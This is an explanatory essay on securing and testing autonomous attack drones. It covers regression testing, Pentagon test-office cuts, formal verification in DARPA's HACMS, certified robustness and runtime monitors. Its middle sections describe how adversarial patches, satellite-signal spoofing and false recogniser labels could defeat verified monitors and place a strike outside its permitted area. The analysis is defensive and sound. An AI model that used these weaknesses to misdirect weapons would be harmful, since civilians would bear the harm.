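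The Pentagon's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Department of War, 2026) has set procedures for cyber tests of ordinary software during development since 25 February 2026.

In December 2025 auditors at GAO criticised the Pentagon's test policies and made 13 recommendations, including that programmes involve testers when they plan a purchase and test repeatedly as the design changes. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, partly with five and not at all with one. It had not addressed any of them by 12 August 2026, according to a letter to the defence secretary published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

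### What an update does to earlier evidence

A test result applies only to the version tested. Testers need 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 0.001. If they run 100 trials a day and the maker releases a new version each month, they will finish just as the next version arrives. If they have only a week before each release, they can run 700 trials, which support a failure rate of at most about 0.0043 if none fail. To keep the limit at 0.001, they have to test more than four times as fast, or the old version has to stay in use until they finish.

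Even monthly releases may be slow. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift*, David Barnett of the software company RTI said the aim is now to update systems within months or weeks, or even daily. RTI sells software that makes such updates easier, so Barnett may be optimistic about the pace.

Some evidence from testing the old version can still apply to the new one. Testers can run both versions on the same recorded scenes and look for differences, which takes little work because nobody has to label the scenes. If the versions agree on 300,000 fresh scenes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.00001 on their rate of disagreement. Adding this to the old version's limit of 0.001 gives a limit of about 0.00101 on the new version's failure rate, with slightly less confidence than before because both limits have to hold.

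Comparing the labels that two versions of the software give the same scenes works well for a code change that should not affect the labels, such as a new length check in the map reader. It works less well after retraining, when developers want some labels to change. If the versions disagree on 2 percent of scenes, people have to examine those scenes to see which version was right, though this is still much less work than examining all of them.

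Matching results on ordinary scenes before and after an update are weak evidence about how the system will respond to attacks. Retraining can change which adversarial patterns fool the model, and a new line of code can make an old error reachable for the first time. The red team therefore has to re-examine the changed part and whatever uses its output, even if every routine test gives the same result as before.

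Continuous testing is meant to deal with this. Each change to the software starts an automatic run of all saved tests, including every attack that testers have found. Testers add scenes from recent operations, and the red team works on the current version throughout the year instead of once before the weapon enters service. The December 2024 manual similarly requires test plans to record how often developers retrain a model and to relate changes in its performance to earlier tests. It also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the weapon is in use, and testers to support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear.

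The main argument for testing each small change is that a weapon with monthly updates will soon share little software with the version that passed its tests. The results of a single large test before the weapon enters service, however careful, then no longer apply to the weapon in use. Testing each small change also makes faults easier to trace, because only a few things could have caused them.

Continuous testing has limits too. Saved tests are better at catching old faults that return than at catching new ones. Recent recordings are hard to get from attack drones that explode and have no radio link, so testers may have to rely on recordings from other aircraft. An intruder who gains access to the automatic test system could learn which attacks it checks for, or make it approve a tampered update. Much of the work still needs people, because a program can report that two versions give different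 results for a vehicle without being able to determine which is right.

### Cuts at the test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military positions. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions, beyond what the law requires, which slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

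Accounts of the size of the cut differ because they start from different numbers. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the earlier staff at 94, including 82 civilians, and a defence official described a cut of more than half. The letter from Warren's office reports cuts of 74 percent in staff and almost 80 percent in budget, and gives 126 authorised civilian positions before the order. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026.

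The office's cyber assessment programme went from 10 positions to 5 and then back up to 9, although some of the authorised positions may be vacant and replacements may have less experience than the people who left. Other groups lost more, including the one that oversees land warfare, which went from 19 positions to 5.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee tests. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The staff have an interest in a larger office, so their view of the risk is not neutral. It is harder to dispute that they had trouble getting test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

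The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributes this to several factors, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it. Office staff worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that this route is outside the office's formal mandate. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list, according to the Warren letter. Autonomous drones seem likely candidates for a fast route, since armies want them quickly and their technology keeps changing.

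Hegseth's critics say he has not shown that the office can still do its job. Congress told the office to report on the reorganisation's effects within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but it had not done so by May 2026. That year's defence authorisation act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. In their letter of August 2026, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and produce the analysis behind the claimed savings.

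They also asked why the office had removed its annual reports from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Pentagon-issued access card to see them. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports. The critics see the removal as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight while military spending rises.

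The official's worry has some basis, because software could combine details that look harmless individually from many years of reports. But the old reports had been public for years, so an adversary who wanted them has probably already saved copies. Withholding future reports would protect more, but it would also hide from the public which weapons had failed their tests.

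## Proof, runtime monitors and varied designs

Testers can repair only the flaws they find, and an enemy may need only one that they missed. Engineers can also protect a weapon without finding every flaw, by proving that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, limiting what the weapon does when something unexpected goes wrong, or building a fleet from several designs so that one flaw doesn't affect every weapon. Each method depends on assumptions, which an enemy can try to make false.

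### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. A simple example is the repaired map reader in the hypothetical drone. It rejects a file if the file's declared length, n, is greater than the available space, c. Otherwise it copies n bytes into positions 0 to n − 1.

A length stored in 32 bits has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the rest of the file can vary too, so nobody could test every file. A proof has to cover only two cases. If n is greater than c, the reader copies nothing. If n is at most c, the last byte goes into position n − 1, which is inside the block. Every file falls into one of these cases, so no file can make this code overwrite neighbouring memory.

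The proof has to describe the computer accurately. Suppose the programmer also wants room for a 16-byte header and makes the reader reject files when n + 16 is greater than c. A 32-bit computer starts again from zero after 4,294,967,295. If n is 4,294,967,290, the sum comes to 10 and the reader accepts the file. A proof that models the computer's arithmetic will fail at this step and expose the error, but one that uses ordinary arithmetic will succeed even though its conclusion is false for the real drone.

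The specification can also be incomplete. If it doesn't restrict who may send a map, the proof will hold even for a reader that accepts maps from the enemy.

### DARPA's red team and the Little Bird

DARPA tested formal verification on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the work for the agency, describe it in *The HACMS program* (2017). One team started with a hobbyist quadcopter and then applied its methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

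A red team first attacked the original vehicles for six weeks. It had the source code and documents, and it found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The testers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the developers of some of the new software, in 2013 the testers also gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere they chose.

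The engineers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software had no memory errors like the map reader's and that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that every valid message reaching the aircraft would eventually affect the motors. The new version still lacked some of the old functions and had only about 80 percent of the satellite-guided route following. The red team got another six weeks with the full source code but could not break in by radio.

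Few buyers could afford to rewrite most of a weapon's software, so the next stage of HACMS isolated the unverified parts instead. It used seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what memory and devices other programs can use. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers spent about two person-years designing and writing it, and 11 more proving that it meets its specification. The proof has about 480,000 lines, and a computer checks each step. It establishes, among other things, that no program can change data unless the system's access rules allow it.

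The engineers put the verified communication software in one partition, or walled-off area, of the aircraft's mission computer, and Linux with unverified camera software in another. To simulate an attacker who had already exploited a zero-day in the Linux partition, they gave the red team administrator access to it, which let the team run any program there. In six weeks, the team wrecked the camera software but failed to get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

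In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while malicious software from a camera and a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack did not affect the flight, according to both the developers' article and DARPA's *HACMS*, though the article mentions one safety pilot on board and *HACMS* mentions two test pilots.

This is stronger evidence than a red team's failure usually provides, since the proof explains why the testers could not get out and would also apply to testers with more time. The proof does not explain the whole result, because much of the software had no such complete proof. DARPA also says that nobody has hacked the system since, including participants at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. This adds little evidence, because DARPA does not say how many people tried or how long they spent.

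The Pentagon has been slow to use these methods more widely. In 2024 the Army applied them to a light vehicle, the MRZR. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the Air Force would try them on the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted armed drone, in a project of about 24 months, so results are unlikely before the middle of 2027. DARPA hopes to shorten the testing of software upgrades, which can take 12 to 18 months for an older weapon.

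*CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80–90 percent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. This seems high, because congressional auditors who reviewed American weapon tests found testers getting in with default passwords, and proving the login program correct would not stop a contractor from leaving one in place. All three writers also worked for or with DARPA, which developed the tools.

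### What the proofs leave out

HACMS assumed that attackers knew everything about the vehicle but had no physical access to it, and that its hardware worked correctly. Jamming was out of scope. These limits suited a programme concerned with remote attacks on many vehicles at once. They exclude a supplier who alters a chip, and an enemy who extracts a secret key from a recovered drone and uses it against the rest of the fleet.

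*What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4, lists further assumptions behind the kernel's proof. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level processor instructions and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct. It also assumes that no device bypasses the kernel by writing directly to memory. Cameras and graphics processors commonly write to memory directly, so a drone builder has to verify the software that controls them or use hardware that restricts them. The proof that secrets don't leak does not cover timing, and an attacker can sometimes infer a secret from how long a calculation takes. The developers also warn that some proven properties hold only on certain processors and configurations.

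Such assumptions have failed before. In 2011 researchers reported 325 bugs in compilers, which translate programs written in the C language into machine instructions. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but they were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware, neither of which the proof covered. The researchers then used about six years of computer time to look for errors in the verified part and found none. Fisher and colleagues cite this case to show that assumptions matter, but it also shows how well the proof worked where it applied.

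HACMS did not produce one theorem covering the whole helicopter. According to the developers' article, the link between the kernel proofs and the security of the complete system remained informal. The article's security argument also depends on strong, correctly written encryption and on the mission software checking whatever it receives from the camera partition.

The most troublesome problem for an autonomous weapon is that an attacker who controls the camera partition can still send false data out of it through the permitted channel. The Little Bird's camera helped with navigation, but the camera software on an autonomous weapon may select what to attack. While working correctly, the kernel could keep a compromised recogniser from accessing the motors and still deliver its label, "fuel tank, 0.93", when the camera is pointing at a bus.

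### Certificates for learned models

Proving that a recogniser labels every tank correctly would require a specification of which images show tanks. Nobody can write one in terms of pixel values, which is why models learn from examples. Researchers therefore usually prove only certified robustness, which means that no change below a certain size to a given image alters its label.

In one approach, the verifier, a program that attempts the proof, calculates ranges. It might allow a pixel value to be anything from 0.47 to 0.53. It then works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could produce, including the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "truck" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no allowed change can alter the label.

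The ranges tend to become too wide. For example, x − x is always zero, but if x lies between −1 and 1, a verifier that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −2 to 2. The verifier can get tighter ranges by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so it can examine the two cases separately for each unit whose input could be either. With 30 such units, there could be 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of them, but large networks remain hard to verify.

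Randomised smoothing, which gives an image the most common label among many noisy copies of it, avoids examining the network's inside. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower limit on the chance that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and pB an upper limit on the chance for any other label. The leading label then cannot change if the attacker's change to the image is smaller than

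R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, the two positions are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula follows from the worst case. An attacker who changes the image by a distance d shifts all the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the position of the leading label by d/σ and raises that of its nearest rival by the same amount. The two positions meet when d equals R, so the leading label stays ahead for any smaller change.

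A radius of 1.16 is useful against a faint change spread over the whole picture. In an image 32 pixels wide and high, it covers a change of about 0.021 to each of the 3,072 numbers. But turning one pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the certified radius. A printed patch that fills 60 by 60 pixels in a larger image and changes each number by 0.5 has a distance of about 52, roughly 45 times the certified radius.

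More noise would give a larger radius, but on a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 looks like heavy static, and a distant truck may disappear in it. The method is also slow. About 300 noisy copies must all get the same label before a tester can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that pA is at least 0.99. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports a claim by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems that its drone processed 30 frames a second while flying at about 20 metres a second. If that drone's computer had to classify 300 copies of each frame, it would finish one frame every 10 seconds, and the drone would travel 200 metres in that time.

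Other certificates do cover patches. One method classifies many narrow strips of an image separately and chooses the label with the most votes. If there are 200 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide and starting one pixel after the last, a patch 30 pixels wide can touch at most 49 of them. If the leading label is more than 98 votes ahead, the patch cannot change the result, whatever its pattern. This works only if the designer knows how large the patch can be. A narrow strip may also show too little of a vehicle for the model to recognise it.

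A certificate of either type guarantees that the label is stable, but a stable label can still be wrong. If the model misclassifies a crop sprayer as a rocket launcher, the certificate may guarantee only that the error will persist.

Proofs about learned models are much less ready for weapons than proofs about code. In September 2025 Mills and colleagues argued that formal methods could secure the Pentagon's systems immediately, but called them "not a silver bullet". They wrote that large neural networks give enemies new ways to corrupt data and exploit algorithms, and that DARPA was still exploring how to secure these networks. Tom's Hardware's 2026 account of the Swedish drone mentions no certificate for the drone's recogniser.

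### A small program that can refuse to fire

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked component that overrides a more complex one when the complex one exceeds set limits. It doesn't have to identify the flaw. In the last phase of HACMS, the Little Bird helicopter received a monitor that kept it inside a permitted area. Engineers proved that the monitor's code met its specification, and seL4 protected that code from the other software. Neither malicious camera software nor a disloyal mechanic's USB stick could make the helicopter leave the area.

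On an autonomous weapon, a monitor could control the circuit that arms the warhead. It might allow an attack only if

the weapon's position is inside the permitted area, the time is before the deadline, and the target's label is on the permitted list.

This takes only a few comparisons, so engineers could plausibly prove the code correct. But the main computer must have no other way to arm the warhead. Designers also need to decide what the weapon does after a refusal, because an aircraft cannot stop in midair. It could return, land or fly into empty ground, but even an unarmed drone can injure someone when it comes down.

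A Swedish test shows where such limits would apply. In BAE's Winter Demo 2026, a drone found several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. It searched for about 200 seconds and finished within 320, without a radio link but with a pilot on standby. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

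Tom's Hardware refers more loosely to human-set parameters and does not say what enforced them. If the same software chose the target and checked the map, one flaw could have made both fail. A separate monitor would still have enforced the limit if it knew where the drone was.

Suppose an enemy sends false satellite signals that shift the drone's calculated position by two kilometres. The monitor compares this position with the map, finds it inside the permitted area and arms the warhead over a village. The monitor's code has worked exactly as the engineers proved it would, but their proof does not cover whether the position it receives is correct.

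The monitor could compare satellite navigation with an estimate from the drone's speed and direction, and refuse to fire if they disagree. But the estimate gets worse with time. If wind adds 2 metres of error every second, the estimate could be wrong by 640 metres after a flight of 320 seconds. An enemy who shifts the satellite reading by less than that may not trigger a refusal. To allow for this, the owner could keep a 640-metre margin inside every edge of the map. A square two kilometres wide would then shrink to one 720 metres wide, with 13 percent of the original area.

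Matching the ground against stored photographs adds another check. But every added check also gives the enemy a way to stop attacks, because the monitor blocks a strike whenever the checks disagree. An army may accept this if it would rather lose a strike than hit the village.

A time limit is the easiest to protect because the monitor can count down from launch on its own clock, without outside input. A limit on target type is the hardest because the monitor gets its labels from the recogniser it is supposed to restrain. An enemy who can make the recogniser label a bus as a tank also defeats the monitor's check.

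A recogniser's mistake can also affect the check on place. Tom's Hardware notes that a drone without a depth sensor can estimate how far away an object is from its known size. The distance is

f × L / l,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, L the object's real length and l its length in the image. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and a car 3.5 metres long occupies 20 pixels. The car is 175 metres away. If the recogniser labels it as a seven-metre military vehicle, the drone will calculate 350 metres and place the target well beyond the car, perhaps on the other side of the map's boundary. Checking the drone's own position again just before it fires would reduce this problem.

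*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) combines runtime monitors with seL4 for existing drones. It points out that earlier work protected a drone from a compromised ground station or from compromised onboard software, but not from both, and claims its design handles both. False position data from the environment would remain a separate problem, because it can mislead the drone without either computer being compromised.

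Even a monitor with perfect data limits only where and when a weapon attacks. If the operators of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had drawn a permitted area around the petrol station, the monitor would not have protected the customers there.

### Several designs instead of one

Monitors and proofs leave the fleet exposed to flaws in whatever they don't cover. An army could limit this exposure by buying several versions of the same weapon. Suppose it replaces 1,000 identical drones with four versions of 250, and each version has an independent 0.001 chance that an enemy will exploit a flaw in it. The expected number of drones lost is still one, but the standard deviation falls from about 32 to about 16, and the chance of losing the whole fleet falls from one in 1,000 to one in a trillion.

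The last figure assumes that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. They had 27 programs written separately at two universities from the same specification, for deciding when to launch an interceptor against a missile, and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

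Programmers do not have to copy each other for this to happen, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)², which equals

p² + the variance of θ(x),

where p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

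For example, 1 percent of inputs might be hard, and each version might fail on a tenth of those and never on the others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but here they do so once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. An enemy who can choose the input makes this worse, because they can send only hard inputs or search copies of both versions for an input that defeats both.

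The versions may also share software, hardware or a specification. Two recognisers from different companies could start from the same public model, and four sets of software could run on the same commercial board. An error in the specification affects every version built to it. An army would probably get more variety from different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, than from two teams training camera models on similar pictures.

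Variety also has drawbacks. Four versions need four sets of tests and patches, a serious burden for an army that already struggles to patch one. An enemy who wants to cause a single scandalous strike on civilians also has four versions to search for a flaw instead of one. Variety therefore protects better against losing the whole fleet than against a single strike of this kind.

Designers can also use variety within a single weapon by requiring two versions of the recogniser to agree before the weapon attacks. This makes a wrong attack less likely, but an enemy can then protect a target by fooling only one version.

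### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Brown and Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits’s Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, say that a claim must be precise enough to disprove and may hold only within a stated scope. Regulators already require assurance cases for some dangerous products. For example, American makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, have to submit them.

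A buyer might want to know whether an enemy could make a small attack drone detonate in the wrong place. The following case supports a narrow claim:

*During one flight, an enemy cannot make the drone detonate its warhead outside the area its owner chose. The enemy has a recovered drone of the same type, a transmitter and control over the scenery, but no access to this drone or its ground station.*

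| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The warhead cannot detonate without a signal from the monitor | Inspection and tests of the circuit | The hardware matches the design |
| 2. The monitor sends the signal only if the position it receives is at least 200 metres inside the area | Proof of the monitor's code | The specification and the loaded map are right |
| 3. No other program can change the monitor or its data | The seL4 proof | The processor, start-up code and devices behave as the proof assumes |
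| **4. The position is never wrong by more than 200 metres (an unknown flaw would break the case here)** | **Flight tests and red-team attacks on two navigation programs that use different sensors** | **No input misleads both programs in the same way** |

If all four steps hold, so does the claim, because the true position is within 200 metres of a position that is at least 200 metres inside the boundary. An undiscovered flaw in the recogniser or the decision logic would not invalidate the argument, because neither can arm the warhead alone. A flaw in the message parser would not invalidate it either, as long as the parser runs in a separate partition and the navigation programs don't use its output.

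Step 4 rests on tests rather than proof. The two teams may have made the same mistake about mountainous terrain, or both programs may use the same faulty altitude reading. An enemy who discovers such a flaw could shift both calculated positions by a kilometre. The monitor would receive two matching answers, and the drone would detonate outside the area even though the proofs in steps 2 and 3 were still valid. Using different navigation programs in different parts of the fleet would limit how many drones the enemy could misdirect this way.

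The claim is also much weaker than most buyers would want, because it allows the drone to attack anything inside the area. A claim that the drone would attack only military vehicles would need a separate step for the recogniser. That step would be supported by tests on ordinary scenes and, at best, a certificate against small changes, so an unknown printed pattern could invalidate it. An owner who cannot support the stronger claim could limit the drone to areas without civilians, but would then need evidence that there are still no civilians there when the drone arrives.

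Topcu and colleagues note that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. If the army moves this drone from open plains to a city, where tall buildings block satellite signals and the stored photographs are out of date, it will have to repeat the tests for step 4, even if the code has not changed.

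## Who should be told about a flaw

Suppose a laboratory technician discovers an altitude reading that misleads both of the drone's navigation programs, and nobody else knows about it. The maker, if told about the flaw, might be able to correct the programs. If the technician tells nobody, every drone will keep the flaw, but a public announcement would also inform the enemy.

### Disclosure in civilian software

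In civilian software, the usual answer is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and they publish the flaw once users can protect themselves. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, acts as a go-between for flaws that threaten critical infrastructure, such as power stations and hospitals. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lists five steps. The agency collects and checks a report, assesses the danger with the maker, works with them on a patch, allows users time to install it, and publishes an advisory with a CVE number. The advisory tells owners which versions are vulnerable, because people often ignore an update if they don't know it fixes something dangerous.

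People who find a flaw usually set a deadline for publishing it in case the maker does nothing. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, popularised a limit of 90 days. CISA may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact an unresponsive maker, even if no patch exists.

In July 2026 CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It advises software makers to accept reports from anyone, whatever their nationality, and to promise not to sue people who search for flaws in good faith. It also advises against non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, which are patches whose release notes don't mention the flaw.

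### Why the procedure fits weapons badly

Most of this advice is hard to follow for a weapon. Its design is secret, so honest outsiders can't legally get a copy to examine. The outsiders with the best access are probably enemy engineers who have wrecks to study, and they have no reason to report anything. A maker also can't invite reports from every country without revealing which parts of the weapon it wants examined.

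Because a weapon's patches can take months to test, a 90-day deadline could also pass while most of the fleet is still vulnerable. Publication would then give the enemy a description of a flaw in drones already at the front.

In a footnote to their joint advice, the agencies recommend public disclosure for commercial and open-source software but non-public disclosure for "government-off-the-shelf" software, which a government develops or owns for its own use. Much weapon software belongs to contractors, and the footnote doesn't explain what they should do. A weapon may also contain a commercial operating system whose maker publishes flaws every month, so the weapon's owner can't keep those flaws secret.

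Soldiers, maintenance crews, allied laboratories and hobbyists who own a circuit board that the weapon also uses might find flaws and want to report them. They therefore need a private way to do so, even if nobody ever publishes the reports.

### What the Pentagon lets outsiders attack

The Pentagon has run a vulnerability disclosure programme since November 2016. Anyone who follows the rules may look for flaws in the systems it covers and report them without facing prosecution. The programme at first covered public websites, and in 2021 the Pentagon extended it to all its publicly accessible information systems, including some industrial controls and connected devices. The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which runs the programme, had processed about 50,000 reports by early 2024.

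Bug bounties are short contests that pay for valid reports. In the Pentagon's first, Hack the Pentagon in spring 2016, more than 1,400 people registered, and participants found 138 valid flaws in a few public websites. The Pentagon paid them about $75,000. The Army and the Air Force later held their own contests. These were cheap ways to find flaws in websites, but unlike weapons, those websites were already open to attack by anyone on the internet.

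The Air Force went further in August 2019 at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, where it let seven vetted researchers handle the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, an F-15 fighter system that collects video and sensor data in flight. The Washington Post reported that they attacked it for two days with malicious software, pliers and screwdrivers, and found serious vulnerabilities that an enemy could have used to shut it down. The Air Force had tried and failed to fix some of these flaws after the same group tested the system without physical access in November 2018.

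The failed repairs may be the most useful result, because a maker who thinks a flaw is fixed has little reason to look at it again, while the finder knows exactly what to retry. But the researchers did not take control of an aircraft. The system records data, so if it failed, the Air Force would lose information, but the flight would not necessarily be in danger. The Air Force also chose the participants and the part they could attack, so the event was closer to a red-team test than to public disclosure.

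Contractors have a separate scheme that grew out of a 2021 pilot described in DC3's *DIB-VDP Pilot 2021 Annual Report*. The scheme handled 128 actionable reports in 2025, according to DC3's *DIB VDP Infographic CY25*. The most common types included information disclosure (21 reports) and cross-site scripting (14 reports), which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Such flaws in web services could help an intruder reach a contractor's design files, but the scheme does not appear to invite anyone to examine the weapons that the contractors build.

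These public programmes don't clearly cover a weapon's onboard software, because a drone in a hangar isn't a publicly accessible information system. A learned model behind a public military website might fall within the rules, but a target recogniser almost certainly does not. The Pentagon's AI office offered a bounty in 2024 for finding bias in language-model chatbots, so the department is willing to pay outsiders to study some models.

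### How Washington decides whether to tell

A government that finds a flaw in somebody else's product can report it or keep it for spying and attack. In the United States, agencies weigh this choice in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017.

A US agency that finds a flaw submits it for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA, as secretariat, circulates the submission, and agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to respond. The Equities Review Board then decides whether to disclose it, by majority vote if its members can't agree. The board includes the Pentagon, the CIA, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which may want to use the flaw. It also includes the Treasury, Commerce,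 Energy, State and Homeland Security departments, whose interests are more often defensive. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal through the National Security Council.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Its criteria fall into four groups:

- defence, including how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw;
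- intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, including whether other means could achieve the same result;
- effects on American companies if the government's knowledge came out;
- effects on relations with other countries.

The board has options besides publishing a flaw or staying silent. It can give some users a way to protect themselves without explaining the flaw, restrict how agencies use it, or warn allied governments in secret. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

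Some flaws never reach the board. An agreement with a foreign government or a company that sold the flaw can prevent disclosure. The charter also excludes poor configuration and devices with no security features by design, so the unencrypted storage in the Zaporizhzhia drone would probably not qualify for review. CISA notes that the board does not review flaws that researchers report to the agency for coordinated disclosure, so researchers can report a flaw without giving the NSA a chance to keep it secret.

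Little is public about the results. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Twenty-nine were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the board had kept at least ten flaws secret before disclosing them. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the 39 were patched.

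The public count of 39 disclosed flaws doesn't show how many the board considered. The board kept about four if it disclosed 90 percent of them, and 39 if it disclosed half. The law, as GovInfo prints it, requires the director to give the congressional intelligence committees the number submitted each year, but in a classified report. That report must also count the flaws that agencies excluded from review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Jason Healey of Columbia University made an older outside estimate using public documents, budgets and interviews. According to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016), he told a DEF CON audience that the NSA's stockpile was far smaller than most of them assumed, in the dozens rather than the hundreds or thousands.

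In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to find and check software vulnerabilities with help from AI companies, and to coordinate patches. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the Treasury to consult the NSA but does not mention the equities process, so a company that submits a flaw can't tell from it whether an agency may keep the flaw for attacks. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, has Pentagon support, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the matters companies must still consider. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*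 (2026), experts said the government had promised too much, though the project could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Weapons come under a different part of the order, which directs officials to prioritize defending national security systems. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) points out that by law these include equipment integral to a weapon. The order doesn't specify how to report a flaw in a weapon.

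### A flaw that both sides fly

The equities process makes little sense for software that only the enemy uses, since no government would report a flaw to the maker of the drones attacking it. If only the government's own forces use the software, the obvious answer is to repair the flaw. The decision is difficult when both sides use the same part. Russian and Western drones have carried the same family of Nvidia boards, and both sides can download open-source autopilots such as ArduPilot.

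Suppose American analysts find a flaw in the message parser of an open-source autopilot. Anyone in radio range can use it to crash a drone. The enemy has 3,000 drones with this autopilot, the United States and its allies have 5,000, and farmers, film crews and rescue services have several hundred thousand.

The best argument for keeping the flaw secret is that exploiting it could bring down enemy drones during an attack, saving the people they would have hit. Telling the developers would get the enemy's drones fixed along with everyone else's. The enemy might even patch first if it needs less testing than the Pentagon does. Publication would also alert criminals, who could crash drones whose amateur owners never install updates.

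Keeping the flaw secret leaves 5,000 friendly drones and all the civilian ones exposed, and the analysts can't know whether the enemy has already found it. The flaw may also be useful in only one battle, because once drones start falling out of the sky together, the enemy will examine them and probably find the cause. Some enemy drones may have no radio, and the flaw wouldn't affect those.

A flaw kept secret can also leak. EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA had developed, appeared online in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many computer owners had not installed it. In May a worm called WannaCry used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had used the flaw for years, which shows why agencies want to keep such flaws secret, but the leak harmed people who had no part in that decision.

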